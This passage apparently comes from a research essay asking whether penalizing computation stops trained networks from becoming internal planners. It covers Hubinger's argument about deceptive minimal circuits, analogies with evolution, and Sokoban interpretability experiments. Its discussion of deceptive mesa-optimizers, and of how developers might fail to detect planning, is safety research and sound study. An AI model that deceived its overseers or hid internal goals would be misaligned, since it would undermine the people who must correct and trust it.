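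Choosing a learner with few gates does not select for few gates in the models it finds. The smallest learner might look for simple models rather than fast ones, and Hubinger thought the simplest program for a complex task was unlikely to have the intended objective. He called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and left open whether some other measure would make a minimal circuit search only among minimal circuits.

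One commenter pointed out that the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit has that property. The rest of the argument depends on whether such a set of tasks exists. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, and said he had included the story about learning to make the existence of such a set plausible.

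Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, was not convinced by that story. People use machine learning to recognise images because they cannot write a direct program for it, but such a program would be faster if someone could find it. The argument for minimal circuits was that they contain no unnecessary computation, so Shah objected that a minimal circuit should contain the correct output of a search instead of the search itself. With several tasks, it could identify the current task and then run the best policy for it.

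Hubinger replied that storage takes too many gates when the set of tasks is large. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and he would be surprised if anything beat a procedure like gradient descent. Shah accepted that no table could cover infinitely many inputs, although any real system meets only finitely many. He still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics, and saw learning as what one does when one doesn't know enough about a problem to write them down.

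The example of the bowl can support either side. The lowest point of a simple bowl, *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, is at −*b*/2*a*, which a circuit can compute in a handful of operations without storing answers or trying candidates. Other convex functions have no such formula, so some kind of step-by-step search is hard to avoid. Whether the smallest circuit searches therefore depends on how much usable structure the tasks have.

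Vendrov thought he and Hubinger disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Hubinger was asking whether a penalty on computation can completely rule out deception, while Vendrov was asking what usually happens. The minimal-circuit argument supports, without reference to humans, the modest conclusion that such a penalty is not guaranteed to rule out deception. It gives little reason to expect planners in a typical network.

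### Good heuristics are hard to find

Shah's direct program might exist but be impossible for any base optimizer to find. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) say in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that something similar could be true of evolution.

Three theories explain how people act sensibly without enormous amounts of computation. The first is that people have a set of simple heuristics suited to different circumstances. The second is that the mind consists of many specialised modules, each of which uses only a small part of the available information. The third is that people use methods that balance the quality of a decision against the computation it takes. According to all three, evolution supplied methods that need little computation.

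Rich and colleagues state evolution's task as a computational problem. The inputs are a set of situations, the way an organism perceives them, the possible actions, and a score for each action in each situation. The output is a mind of the required type whose average score reaches some minimum and whose cost stays below some maximum. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for all three types, which means that no efficient method solves every case, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept. They prove this by translating a puzzle already known to be hard into the evolutionary problem. The puzzle is to decide whether one can choose groups from a given collection of three-member groups so that every member appears exactly once. An efficient way to evolve good heuristics would therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently.

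A mind that lists every action, works out the consequences and picks the best is easy to produce by comparison, because one short program does this for any environment. But running that program takes an astronomical amount of computation. Here the toy model's division of labour becomes extreme, and either the base optimizer or the system faces an impossible amount of work.

Rich and colleagues note that their result covers randomised processes as well as deterministic ones, so it should apply to gradient descent as much as to natural selection. But it is a worst-case result. Real environments may have regularities that make good heuristics easy to find, and the success of plants and bacteria suggests that many do. Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution did only part of the work and left minds to configure their own strategies flexibly. If that is right for training too, then using a heavy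 penalty on computation to leave all the work to the base optimizer will sometimes produce a system that does badly instead of one with excellent heuristics.

### A prey animal that plans

These arguments imply that planning is worthwhile in varied environments, but they don't show which environments are varied enough. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, tested this with simulated animals. Their starting point was that vertebrates can see about 100 times further in air than in water. A fish that spots a predator may have a second to react, while an animal on land may have time to consider what to do.

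A simulated prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise. The prey knew the grid's layout and how the predator chose its moves, but it could not always see the predator.

In one version the prey planned by simulating possible futures before each move, up to a limit of 5,000 states, with the same kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses. With four possible moves at each step there are 4,096 sequences of six moves, so the limit let it look about six moves ahead. Looking 14 moves ahead in the same way would have required about 268 million sequences.

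In the other version, the prey acted from habit. Mugan and MacIver gave it complete routes that had worked for the planner, and it favoured those with a good record. Once it picked a route, it followed that route to the end, whatever the predator did.

They first tried an empty grid, as in open water, where the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. The further the planner could see, the more it gained from simulating extra states. But habit did about as well as the best planner at every distance, because nearly all the successful routes followed similar paths along the edge.

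To model land, Mugan and MacIver let the prey see any distance and added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. They tested ten densities of obstacles with 20 random layouts each, for 147,150 runs in all. Planning clearly beat habit at the middle densities, where patches of cover alternate with open ground. There, the planning prey changed its route depending on what the predator did, and hid behind obstacles or led the predator astray. With few or very many obstacles, the difference was not statistically significant. When they restricted the prey's sight in the layouts that most favoured planning, planning lost most of its value, because the prey was often wrong about where the predator was.

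They then compared the patchiness of their layouts with measurements from natural habitats. Planning had a significant advantage in layouts that resembled land, but none in those that resembled open coastal water or dense underwater habitats such as coral reefs. Satellite images showed that the patchiness of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, which resembles the places where early human ancestors lived, is in the range that favours planning.

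This fits the toy model. Planning helped most where the best action depended most on what the predator had just done, which is what a large *N* is supposed to capture. The benefit did not simply rise with the number of obstacles.

The simulations measure how much planning helps the prey, but they don't account for the time and computation it takes. The predator never gained ground while the prey was thinking, and the prey faced no penalty for simulating 5,000 states instead of 100. In their supplementary notes, Mugan and MacIver say that their planner is not biologically feasible, and treat it as an upper limit on what a real animal could achieve with more efficient methods.

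The comparison with habit also gave planning an advantage, because prey that follow a fixed route ignore the predator, while a heuristic can take the predator into account. A table listing the best move for each combination of prey and predator positions would let the prey respond to the predator without looking ahead. It would need 225 × 225 = 50,625 entries, which is not many for a computer, plus more for when the predator is out of sight. The table's main weakness is that it suits only one layout. Covering all 200 layouts would take about ten million entries, and an animal in unfamiliar country would still have no table for it.

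In one set of runs, the prey followed habit until it was about to enter a region with many connections to other squares, then planned until it left. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. A penalty on planning would therefore have to be much larger to eliminate this useful planning than to eliminate the rest.

The other concerns reptiles, which have lived in the same habitats as mammals and birds but show less evidence of planning. Mugan and MacIver consider three explanations. Reptiles may plan without anyone having noticed, their eyes may be too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs, or they may lack the computing power. Among animals heavier than a kilogram, warm-blooded species have brains 10 to 40 times larger for their body size than cold-blooded ones, and warm neurons work faster. Mugan and MacIver lean towards the last explanation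 but say there isn't enough evidence to decide. If it is right, a limit on computation did prevent a whole class of animals from planning, even though they would have benefited from it, and humans are the wrong example for judging what such limits usually do.

### How training differs from ancestral life

Planning could have been worth the computation for human ancestors without being worth it in training. Human ancestors met situations that no earlier generation had met, and many of their hardest problems involved other people, who changed their own behaviour in response. A network usually trains on tasks that its developers have chosen, and gradient descent can return to the same task many times before anyone relies on the result. Developers also use a great deal of computation in advance, which favours stored heuristics.

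In the toy model, this objection means that *N* is smaller and *P* is larger for a network than for our ancestors. Hubinger and colleagues support it: they suggested making mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping tasks narrow, for instance by building many specialised AI services instead of one general system. But the objection then depends on what developers choose to build. It is much stronger for a system that reads X-rays than for one meant to do any office job.

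Training can compute far more in advance than natural selection could, and can store more of the results. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in species without culture, everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, so only changes to the genome carry over. (The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities might suddenly generalise far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.) A network's weights, by contrast, keep what training has put there. A version of the essay titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that each leading model uses geometrically more computation than the one before.

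Human history suggests a limit to this objection, however. People inherited a similar store through culture, but they kept planning because they used it to take on new problems. If AI developers likewise move on to harder tasks whenever training has made the old ones routine, *N* will keep growing along with *P*.

### Learning to predict text

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining only partly consists of repeating the same tasks, because the network rarely sees the same long passage twice. Developers typically go through most of the text once or a few times, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens.

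Regularities within passages, such as grammar, common facts and stock phrases, recur throughout training. *N* is enormous if we count whole passages, but much smaller if we count only the regularities that are enough to predict most words. A model may be able to continue a new sequence of words using only heuristics it has already learned, so this kind of novelty, by itself, gives little reason to expect planning.

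Something like search does help to predict some text, because planners wrote it. The next move in a recorded chess game, or the next line of a proof, may result from a long comparison of alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a system that predicts people might need to model how they choose, and could then reuse that machinery to make its own choices. But a network could also predict many of these moves by recognising patterns, as chess programs do when they decide which moves to examine.

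Pretraining also averages the benefit of search over many tokens that don't need it. If one token in 1,000 depends on a search, and searching improves the prediction of that token by two bits, the average improvement is 0.002 bits per token. The network may still learn to search if it has capacity to spare, but search competes for that capacity with every regularity that helps predict ordinary text. A network of limited depth also has room for only a short search before each token.

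The objection from evolution's environment is therefore fairly strong for pretraining. Pretraining gives models only a weak incentive to plan, on a small part of the text, and it uses an extraordinary amount of computation to develop the heuristics that compete with planning.

### Learning to finish long tasks

The objection is weaker for the reinforcement learning that now often follows pretraining, in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour led to a good result. In one common kind of task, the model acts as an agent over many steps, for example to find and fix a bug in a large piece of software. It opens files, runs tests and edits code, and the reward may come only at the end.

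Such tasks are diverse and branching, which in Hubinger and colleagues' view makes search attractive. Each piece of software is different, an early mistake can make all the later work useless, and a test result may make the original approach pointless. An agent that can weigh two approaches before starting has an advantage over one that always starts with the most common approach. If the agent also works with people or other agents, its environment is social in some of the ways ancestral life was.

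These agents can also do more computation before they act. A model that writes out its reasoning can read it again, and this gives it the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour planners. On Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for Gemma 3 27B, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning before acting raises the upper limit to more than 11 million serial steps, a thousand times the limit for a single pass. A model may not use that many steps, but the limit that made planning difficult in pretraining is no longer much of an obstacle. An agent that writes down three ways to fix a fault, predicts the result of each and picks one is planning explicitly, even if no single pass through the network contains a search.

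Training differs from ancestral life in other ways. A forager who misjudged a river might not get a second chance, while an agent in training can fail at the same repair a thousand times, and gradient descent can adjust it after each attempt. If the training tasks are few, the model may simply memorise solutions. Developers can also give the agent a search tool, such as a route finder, which should reduce the benefit of learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues expected any built-in optimization to have this effect.

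We do not know whether planning is worthwhile in this setting, because nobody has measured how many bits of training it takes to give a language model a useful search, or how many truly different instances a collection of several thousand software tasks contains. In the extended model at λ = 0.9, the threshold is 100 different instances. Several thousand would be far above it, but if most of the tasks can be solved with the same few dozen heuristics, the number of truly different instances would be below it.

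Each token an agent writes takes time and money, so developers have a reason to limit the number of tokens or reward shorter solutions. Both measures restrict written reasoning but not the computation inside each forward pass. A model under this pressure therefore gains by moving whatever planning it can from its written reasoning into the passes it has to make anyway.

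## What gradient descent can change that natural selection cannot

Premise 4 could also fail because natural selection and gradient descent search differently. Natural selection keeps or loses whole organisms, so wasteful planning can survive in an animal that succeeds for other reasons. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, so it might remove the wasteful planning and leave everything else in place. Human planning would then be weak evidence about whether trained networks will plan.

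### How each process finds out what to change

A human child carries about 75 new mutations, based on the directly measured mutation rate and the roughly six billion DNA letters in a cell. These mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. The number of descendants the child leaves depends on all her genes and a good deal of luck. Suppose one mutation makes her brain use less energy and another weakens her heart. If she dies before having children, both disappear. If she has children, some may inherit the first mutation without the second, but a small saving in energy takes many generations to noticeably affect the number of descendants.

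*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares natural selection to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, and at the end gets a single bit of information about all of them. Working out which decisions deserve the praise or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Natural selection solves it by brute force, because good decisions become more common among the survivors.

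A computer can do much better with a neural network, because it carries out every operation in the network and can retrace them. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight *w*₁ and multiplies the result by a second weight *w*₂. With an input of 2, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 0.5, the intermediate value is 6 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 4. The computer then works backwards:

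- Raising the output slightly lowers the loss by four times as much, so the gradient for the output is −4.
- Raising *w*₂ raises the output by six times as much, so the gradient for *w*₂ is −4 × 6 = −24.
- Raising *w*₁ raises the intermediate value by twice as much, and half of that reaches the output, so the gradient for *w*₁ is −4 × 0.5 × 2 = −4.

If we raise *w*₂ by 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.24. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once, however many weights there are.

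Blind search falls further behind gradient descent as the number of weights grows. Suppose the loss is a round bowl with *N* dimensions, one for each weight. Gradient descent with the right step size reaches the bottom in one step. Blind search changes all the weights at random and keeps the change only if the loss falls. Even with the best size of change, each attempt covers on average about 0.2/*N* of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 3.4 × *N* attempts, or 3.4 billion for a billion weights. Real losses are not round bowls, and blind search does better when only a few directions matter. A population that mixes its genes also adapts faster than a single line of descent.

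### The limit in which the two agree

Blind search is slower, but it need not lead anywhere different. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a simple way to train a network by mutation. At each step they add a small random number to every weight and compute the new loss. If the loss has fallen, they keep the change. If it has risen by Δ*U*, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), where a larger β means they are less likely to accept a worse network. They proved that as the mutations become very small, the average change at each step approaches:

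average change in weights = −(β × σ² / 2) × gradient

Here σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the process accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the weights still move down the gradient on average, but their speed no longer depends on how steep the gradient is.

The researchers tested this by training two networks to reproduce a sine wave, one with 90 weights and the other with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. They ran the mutation process 1,000 times on the small network and 100 times on the large one, and the average of the runs nearly matched the network that gradient descent produced. The agreement broke down when they made the mutations larger. On the small network, ten mutation attempts corresponded to one gradient step, so the 1,000 runs together used 10,000 attempts for every gradient step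 they reproduced.

The proof covers a single network that mutates on its own, not methods in which a population of networks exchanges information or in which mutations change the wiring. Whitelam and colleagues compare it to the proof that a large enough network can represent any smooth function, a result that helps people understand a tool but doesn't necessarily help them solve a problem with it. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also relate evolutionary algorithms to gradient descent through an equivalence that holds in a limit.

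We should expect the gradient to appear in such results. How much a very small random change alters the loss depends only on the slope of the loss, so if mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the slope can set the average direction of movement.

The same reasoning works for a simplified model of natural selection. Suppose that:

- a genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers;
- fitness depends on those numbers in a way that never changes;
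- mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction;
- each parent has two offspring, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent;
- genes never mix between lineages.

The lineage then climbs the fitness gradient on average. We can replace the last two assumptions with a large population that mixes its genes freely and never splits into species.

Real organisms meet none of these conditions exactly. DNA has four discrete letters, and fitness depends on what other organisms do, so the fitness gradient changes as the population evolves. The noise also differs, because in practice gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of examples, and a single example can make the changes to two weights correlated. Random mutations in the simplified model have no such correlations.

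Even so, these results weaken the objection that natural selection is a poor guide to gradient descent just because it has no gradients. Two processes that change the same parameters in small steps under the same loss tend to move in the same direction. So we need to ask whether a network's loss penalizes planning, and whether its weights are comparable to genes.

### Putting running time into the loss

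An ordinary language model performs the same number of operations whatever its weights are. The gradient of running time with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent cannot use its precision to remove waste that the loss does not measure.

If such a network contains a search whose result never affects the output, the gradient for the weights in that search is also zero, so the loss does not change them. However, developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is one ten-thousandth, these weights shrink to 37% of their original size after 10,000 steps and to less than 0.01% after 100,000. Weight decay can therefore remove useless planning, much as mutation and selection removed the eyes of cavefish, but it does not remove planning that improves the output. It can even favour general procedures. Vendrov mentioned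 an experiment in which weight decay slowly replaced memorised answers with an algorithm that worked on new cases.

Developers who want to penalise running time must first let it vary. They also need a penalty that changes smoothly with the network's weights, which is difficult because the number of steps is a whole number. In 2016, Alex Graves proposed a solution called adaptive computation time. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step and stops when the sum of these numbers reaches almost 1. Its answer is an average of the results of all the steps, weighted by the same numbers.

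If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total is only 0.8 after two steps, so the network takes a third. The penalty is a constant that the developers choose, multiplied by the sum of the number of steps and the amount by which the total fell short of 1 before the last step. Here the sum is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. Gradient descent can reduce the shortfall by raising the first two numbers, because the shortfall changes smoothly even though the number of steps does not. If those numbers reach 0.4 and 0.6, the network stops after two steps and the sum falls to 2 + 0.6 = 2.6.

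The objection is strong for a penalty like this. Chance would have swamped selection on a human ancestor's energy use if the saving was smaller than about seven minutes of hard thought a day. Gradient descent has no such fixed threshold. Suppose the penalty pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, with a push one-thousandth the size of the typical random change per step. After a million steps, the pushes add up to 1,000 times that typical change. The random changes add up to about the same amount because they partly cancel. After that, the push dominates. A penalty far too small for natural selection to act on can therefore shape a network if training lasts long enough and the push keeps the same direction.

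But this penalty counts only serial steps, so a search that evaluates many candidates side by side within one step adds nothing to it.

### When the feedback comes only at the end

Length penalties for language models are less precise. A developer might subtract a small amount from the reward for each token the model writes. The reward comes after the whole answer, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then has to determine which tokens to make more likely.

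*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses a network that learns to play the video game Pong to illustrate the problem. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. The simplest training method encourages all 2,400 decisions in the games it won and discourages all 17,600 in the games it lost. If the network returned the ball well at decision 50 of a lost game but missed it at decision 150, training discourages the good return too. The method still works because good returns are slightly more common in games that end in a win, and the errors average out over thousands of games.

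Reasoning in words has the same problem. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, spends 300 of them comparing two approaches, and gets the right answer. A length penalty lowers the reward for the whole text without distinguishing those 300 tokens from the rest. Training can determine whether the comparison was worthwhile only by sampling many answers with and without it. Backpropagation computes exactly how each weight affected the choice of each token, but not which tokens mattered.

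This puts reinforcement learning somewhere between natural selection and the two-weight example. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to play Atari games by evolution, letting thousands of slightly different copies play and then combining them into a new network according to their scores. More standard reinforcement learning needed between a third and a tenth as many games, and its advantage was larger on harder games. That advantage is much smaller than the one in the round bowl. So gradient descent is better at removing wasteful planning from a single pass through the network, where developers seldom penalise computation, than from written reasoning, where they often do.

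### Does a fixed budget squeeze search out?

Even without an explicit penalty, search has to compete with heuristics for the network's limited capacity. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* bases its main argument on this competition. It disputes the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that a base optimizer will favour search because search is a compressed version of the policy it finds.

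Vendrov accepts that this describes how people write programs. Programmers look for the shortest program that solves the problem, because their time is usually worth more than the computer's. If the amount of computation doesn't matter, the shortest program is nearly always a search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. The program is only a few lines long, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

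Deep learning reverses these conditions, because a network has a fixed amount of computation and an enormous number of weights in which to store things. A search uses scarce computation to save plentiful storage, so Vendrov expected a better set of heuristics to beat a search in most cases. He also doubted that gradient descent has much preference for short descriptions. He thought it prefers functions with small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity.

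He made an exception for goal-directed systems that steer by feedback, as a thermostat does, instead of searching, as well as for the randomised mazes already mentioned. He also speculated that an agent trained end to end might be safer than an AI tool that writes code, because the tool, like human programmers, would tend to write code that does explicit search over simple objectives.

Wentworth replied that search and heuristics are compatible. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be, rather than listing possible trips. They solve an easier problem first by ignoring most of the constraints. This also works in a maze. If you ignore the walls, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length helps you choose which corridor to try next. Ignoring constraints is therefore a general way to produce heuristics, and a network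 that can do it needn't store separate heuristics for every task.

He added that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a person with little free time should check the calendar first whether they are planning a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. A network that has learned good heuristics for its environment could reuse them to search for almost any objective, so search would need less extra capacity than Vendrov had assumed.

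Vendrov conceded much of this in the comments on Wentworth's post. He called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument and said it made him substantially more inclined to expect networks to learn something like A*, the route-finding algorithm, despite the computation it uses. He added the point to his own list of exceptions.

He kept his position on two other points. The first was recursion, as in splitting the route from Los Angeles to Seattle at a halfway point. He thought this would favour search only in recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. In an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models), each layer has its own weights, so a routine in layer 5 is not available in layer 20 unless training builds it there too. This restriction matters less for models that write out their reasoning, because each new token runs through the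 same layers.

The second was the claim that training favours compact programs. If large networks were really short programs, he argued, engineers should be able to shrink GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 to 100. They managed a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, who was working on the mathematics of this question, doubted that the test was fair, because a network can have many ways to vary its weights together without changing its output, even if no individual weight can be deleted. He also had calculations suggesting that a preference for small weights and a preference for simple descriptions might be nearly the same. Developers have since trained models less than a tenth the size of GPT-3 that outperform it, so the factor of two probably reflects the methods of the time.

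Their disagreement about compactness is about how often search is worth the capacity it uses. Neither argues that gradient descent would remove a search that is worth it.

Gradient descent may also fail to find such a search. Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of reachability. Almost all training methods, including genetic algorithms, improve a system by small local changes, so they reach a planner only if there is a path to it along which performance improves more or less steadily. A search algorithm may need most of its parts before it helps at all. The same difficulty applies to natural selection, but human planning shows that at least one such path existed for brains.

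It is easier to imagine training moving a network from search to heuristics than the reverse. Suppose a network uses search on a task that comes up repeatedly in training. Gradient descent can build a heuristic for the task alongside the search. As the heuristic improves, the output depends less on the search, until changing the weights that the search uses no longer increases the loss. Training can then shrink those weights or repurpose them. Natural selection can in principle replace deliberation with instinct in the same way, but it has to fit the instincts into a genome.

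### The small genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome amounts to 0.8 gigabytes. Natural selection seems to preserve only around a tenth of it. Networks are much larger:

| | Contents | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the human genome that selection preserves | 0.3 billion letters | 0.08 gigabytes |
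| Whole human genome | 3.1 billion letters | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion weights, 16 bits each | 54 gigabytes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights, 16 bits each | 350 gigabytes |

GPT-3 is about 450 times the size of the whole human genome and about 4,500 times the size of the part that selection preserves. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, or about 16,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome cannot list them and has to specify rules for growing a brain.

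Natural selection acts on DNA, which produces the brain's structure only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and it puts pressure on that structure to be compressible. Gradient descent sets the weights directly, so it has no such funnel.

Under the 2019 hypothesis, human ancestors faced a pressure towards short descriptions, which should favour mesa-optimizers, and a pressure towards little computation, which should disfavour them. If humans plan because a general procedure takes up less of the genome than a large stock of instincts, planning may have survived the penalty on energy use only because of the pressure towards short descriptions. A network with hundreds of gigabytes of storage and a penalty on running time would face the second pressure without the first. Vendrov listed this difference as a reason not to rely on the human example, and a defender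 of computation penalties needs to identify a difference of this kind.

A commenter on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* thought Vendrov overstated the importance of the genome, and doubted that humans would have been nearly as successful without search, whatever the size of their genome. The steam engine supports this. On this view, humans plan because their tasks are varied, and training on similarly varied tasks would lead even a network with plenty of storage to plan.

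A second reply is that a small genome explains human learning better than it explains human planning. A genome that cannot list the brain's 100 trillion connections can still specify a procedure that sets them through experience, and an adult has had decades to store habits in them. The experiments on human choice show that people do form such habits but still plan when a decision is unfamiliar or important. Lack of storage is therefore a poor explanation for planning in adults, although the genome could still explain where the capacity to plan came from.

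Networks are also under some pressure to compress. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's size limits how complicated a function it can represent, so training has to get as much performance as possible out of that size. Developers commonly train a language model on more than ten tokens of text for every weight, which is too much for it to store word for word. But this compression is far milder than fitting the instructions for building a brain into less than a gigabyte of DNA. Stronger compression could be needed if developers train one system to design networks for many different tasks, or spread training over many computers with slow connections between them.

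### What evolution corresponds to

Comparing the genome with a network's weights assumes that the two are counterparts, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He starts from a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Its inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and its outer algorithm edits the inner one to play better. In the human case, the inner algorithm is the brain's and the outer one is natural selection. But the brain's algorithm is itself a learning algorithm, so either natural selection or the brain's own learning might correspond to training.

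Byrnes thinks natural selection corresponds mostly to the work of AI engineers, who choose a network's architecture, reward and learning method, and that training corresponds to a person's learning within their lifetime. He expected people to build advanced AI this way too, because people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. Answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he repeated that evolution mostly corresponds to designing a learning algorithm. He also named an opposing school, which includes the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

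Pope takes a similar view to Byrnes. He says the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and natural selection then shifts the balance of inherited traits only slightly.

If natural selection built circuits for planning into the brain, as an engineer might write a tree search into a chess program, then human planning does not show that training would discover search by itself. So it matters how much of the human capacity to plan comes from the genome and how much from experience, which is part of what the two schools dispute.

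The relevant penalty on thinking also changes, from descendants lost because the brain uses energy to whatever discourages thinking while a person learns, such as effort and lost time. People plan despite these penalties, but they stop once a task becomes routine, as they do when they learn to drive. Those who hope that computation penalties will discourage planning would expect this. On Byrnes's view, the human case suggests that learning under such pressure stops people from planning in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones.

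Some machine learning systems do fit the older comparison. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a network that chooses the left or right arm of a maze, where the reward sometimes switches sides. Training adjusts the network's weights over many rounds, after which they stay fixed. The network still keeps a memory of its recent failures and changes arm after a few of them. Training, like natural selection, has produced a system that learns, and it plays no further part when that system runs. Language models can likewise pick up a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Engineers did not write that learning procedure by hand, which counts against Byrnes's expectation that they would.

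The maze also shows how such training can replace heavy computation with a simple rule. An ideal player would consider every possible sequence of rewards and work out the best response to each, which soon takes an impossible amount of computation. The trained network may need only a rule such as "switch after a few failures". Training finds that rule over many rounds, so the network doesn't have to work it out again. This process resembles evolution, and it precomputes the rule without any penalty on running time.

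*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the comparison at a more basic level, objecting that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so people who cite it have to imagine a loss function for it. This is a serious problem for arguments about whether AI systems will share their designers' goals, but the argument about cost requires only that ancestors who used more energy or time left fewer descendants, other things being equal. The objection about loss functions is still partly right, because a network's loss function usually stays the same throughout a training run, whereas fitness changes with the population.

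In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will act as natural selection and favour selfish ones. They reply that a process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They emphasise the foresight of engineers, who can predict some of the effects of a change, copy improvements from one system to another and replace a whole design at once. The closest biological parallel is domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as docility. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could become very dangerous.

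Their argument also applies to a computation penalty, although it is not about planning. Developers who find a planner in their network can raise the penalty, change the tasks or start again, whereas nobody adjusted the energy budget of human ancestors when they began to plan. But developers have to find the planner first, and they cannot tell from a network's training scores whether it plans, as breeders can tell from watching a dog whether it is docile. Gradient descent has no foresight of its own, so within each training run it will keep whatever lowers the loss.

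## What trained networks do when computation has a price

Researchers can also test directly whether trained networks plan when computation is limited, without relying on an analogy to evolution. They train a network, look for plans inside it, and change those plans to see whether its behaviour changes too. The clearest results come from games, where networks with no built-in search have learned to work out several moves in advance. In most of these experiments, the network's design limited how much it could compute, but computing more within that limit did not lower its score. In others, any extra time spent computing did lower the score.

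### A network that behaves like a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on 900,000 generated levels with four boxes each. "Model-free" means that they did not give the network the rules or a search procedure. It took the board as input, chose a move and received rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, and a small penalty for every move.

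The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over from one move to the next. After a billion moves of training, it solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from few examples, and do better with more time. To test the last, they began each level with up to ten moves that had no effect, so the network ran its layers several more times on the same board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A table of stored answers would not have improved with the delay, but heuristics that take several passes to settle on an answer might improve as much as a planner, so the improvement could come from either.

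A deeper version of the network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search written by programmers and guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours. The deeper network used less than a twelfth of the time. If it was planning, a penalty on computation heavy enough to make tree search not worthwhile could still leave this kind of planning in place.

### Reading the plan and changing it

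Researchers use probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity, to find out what such a network does internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a Sokoban network of the same design. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the player would next step onto the square.

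The probes had only 160 parameters each, too few to solve the puzzle themselves, and probes that saw the board instead of the network's activity did far worse. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. When a route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one that worked.

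Searching from both ends takes much less computation, just as a good halfway point reduced the computation for Wentworth's traveller to Seattle. The Sokoban network learned this method through training.

Even if probes can read a plan from a network's activity, the plan might not influence what the network does. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then used the directions the probes had learned to change the network's internal activity so that it represented the long route as its path and the short one as unused. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions.

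| Layer changed | Player's route: probe direction | Player's route: random direction | Box's route: probe direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

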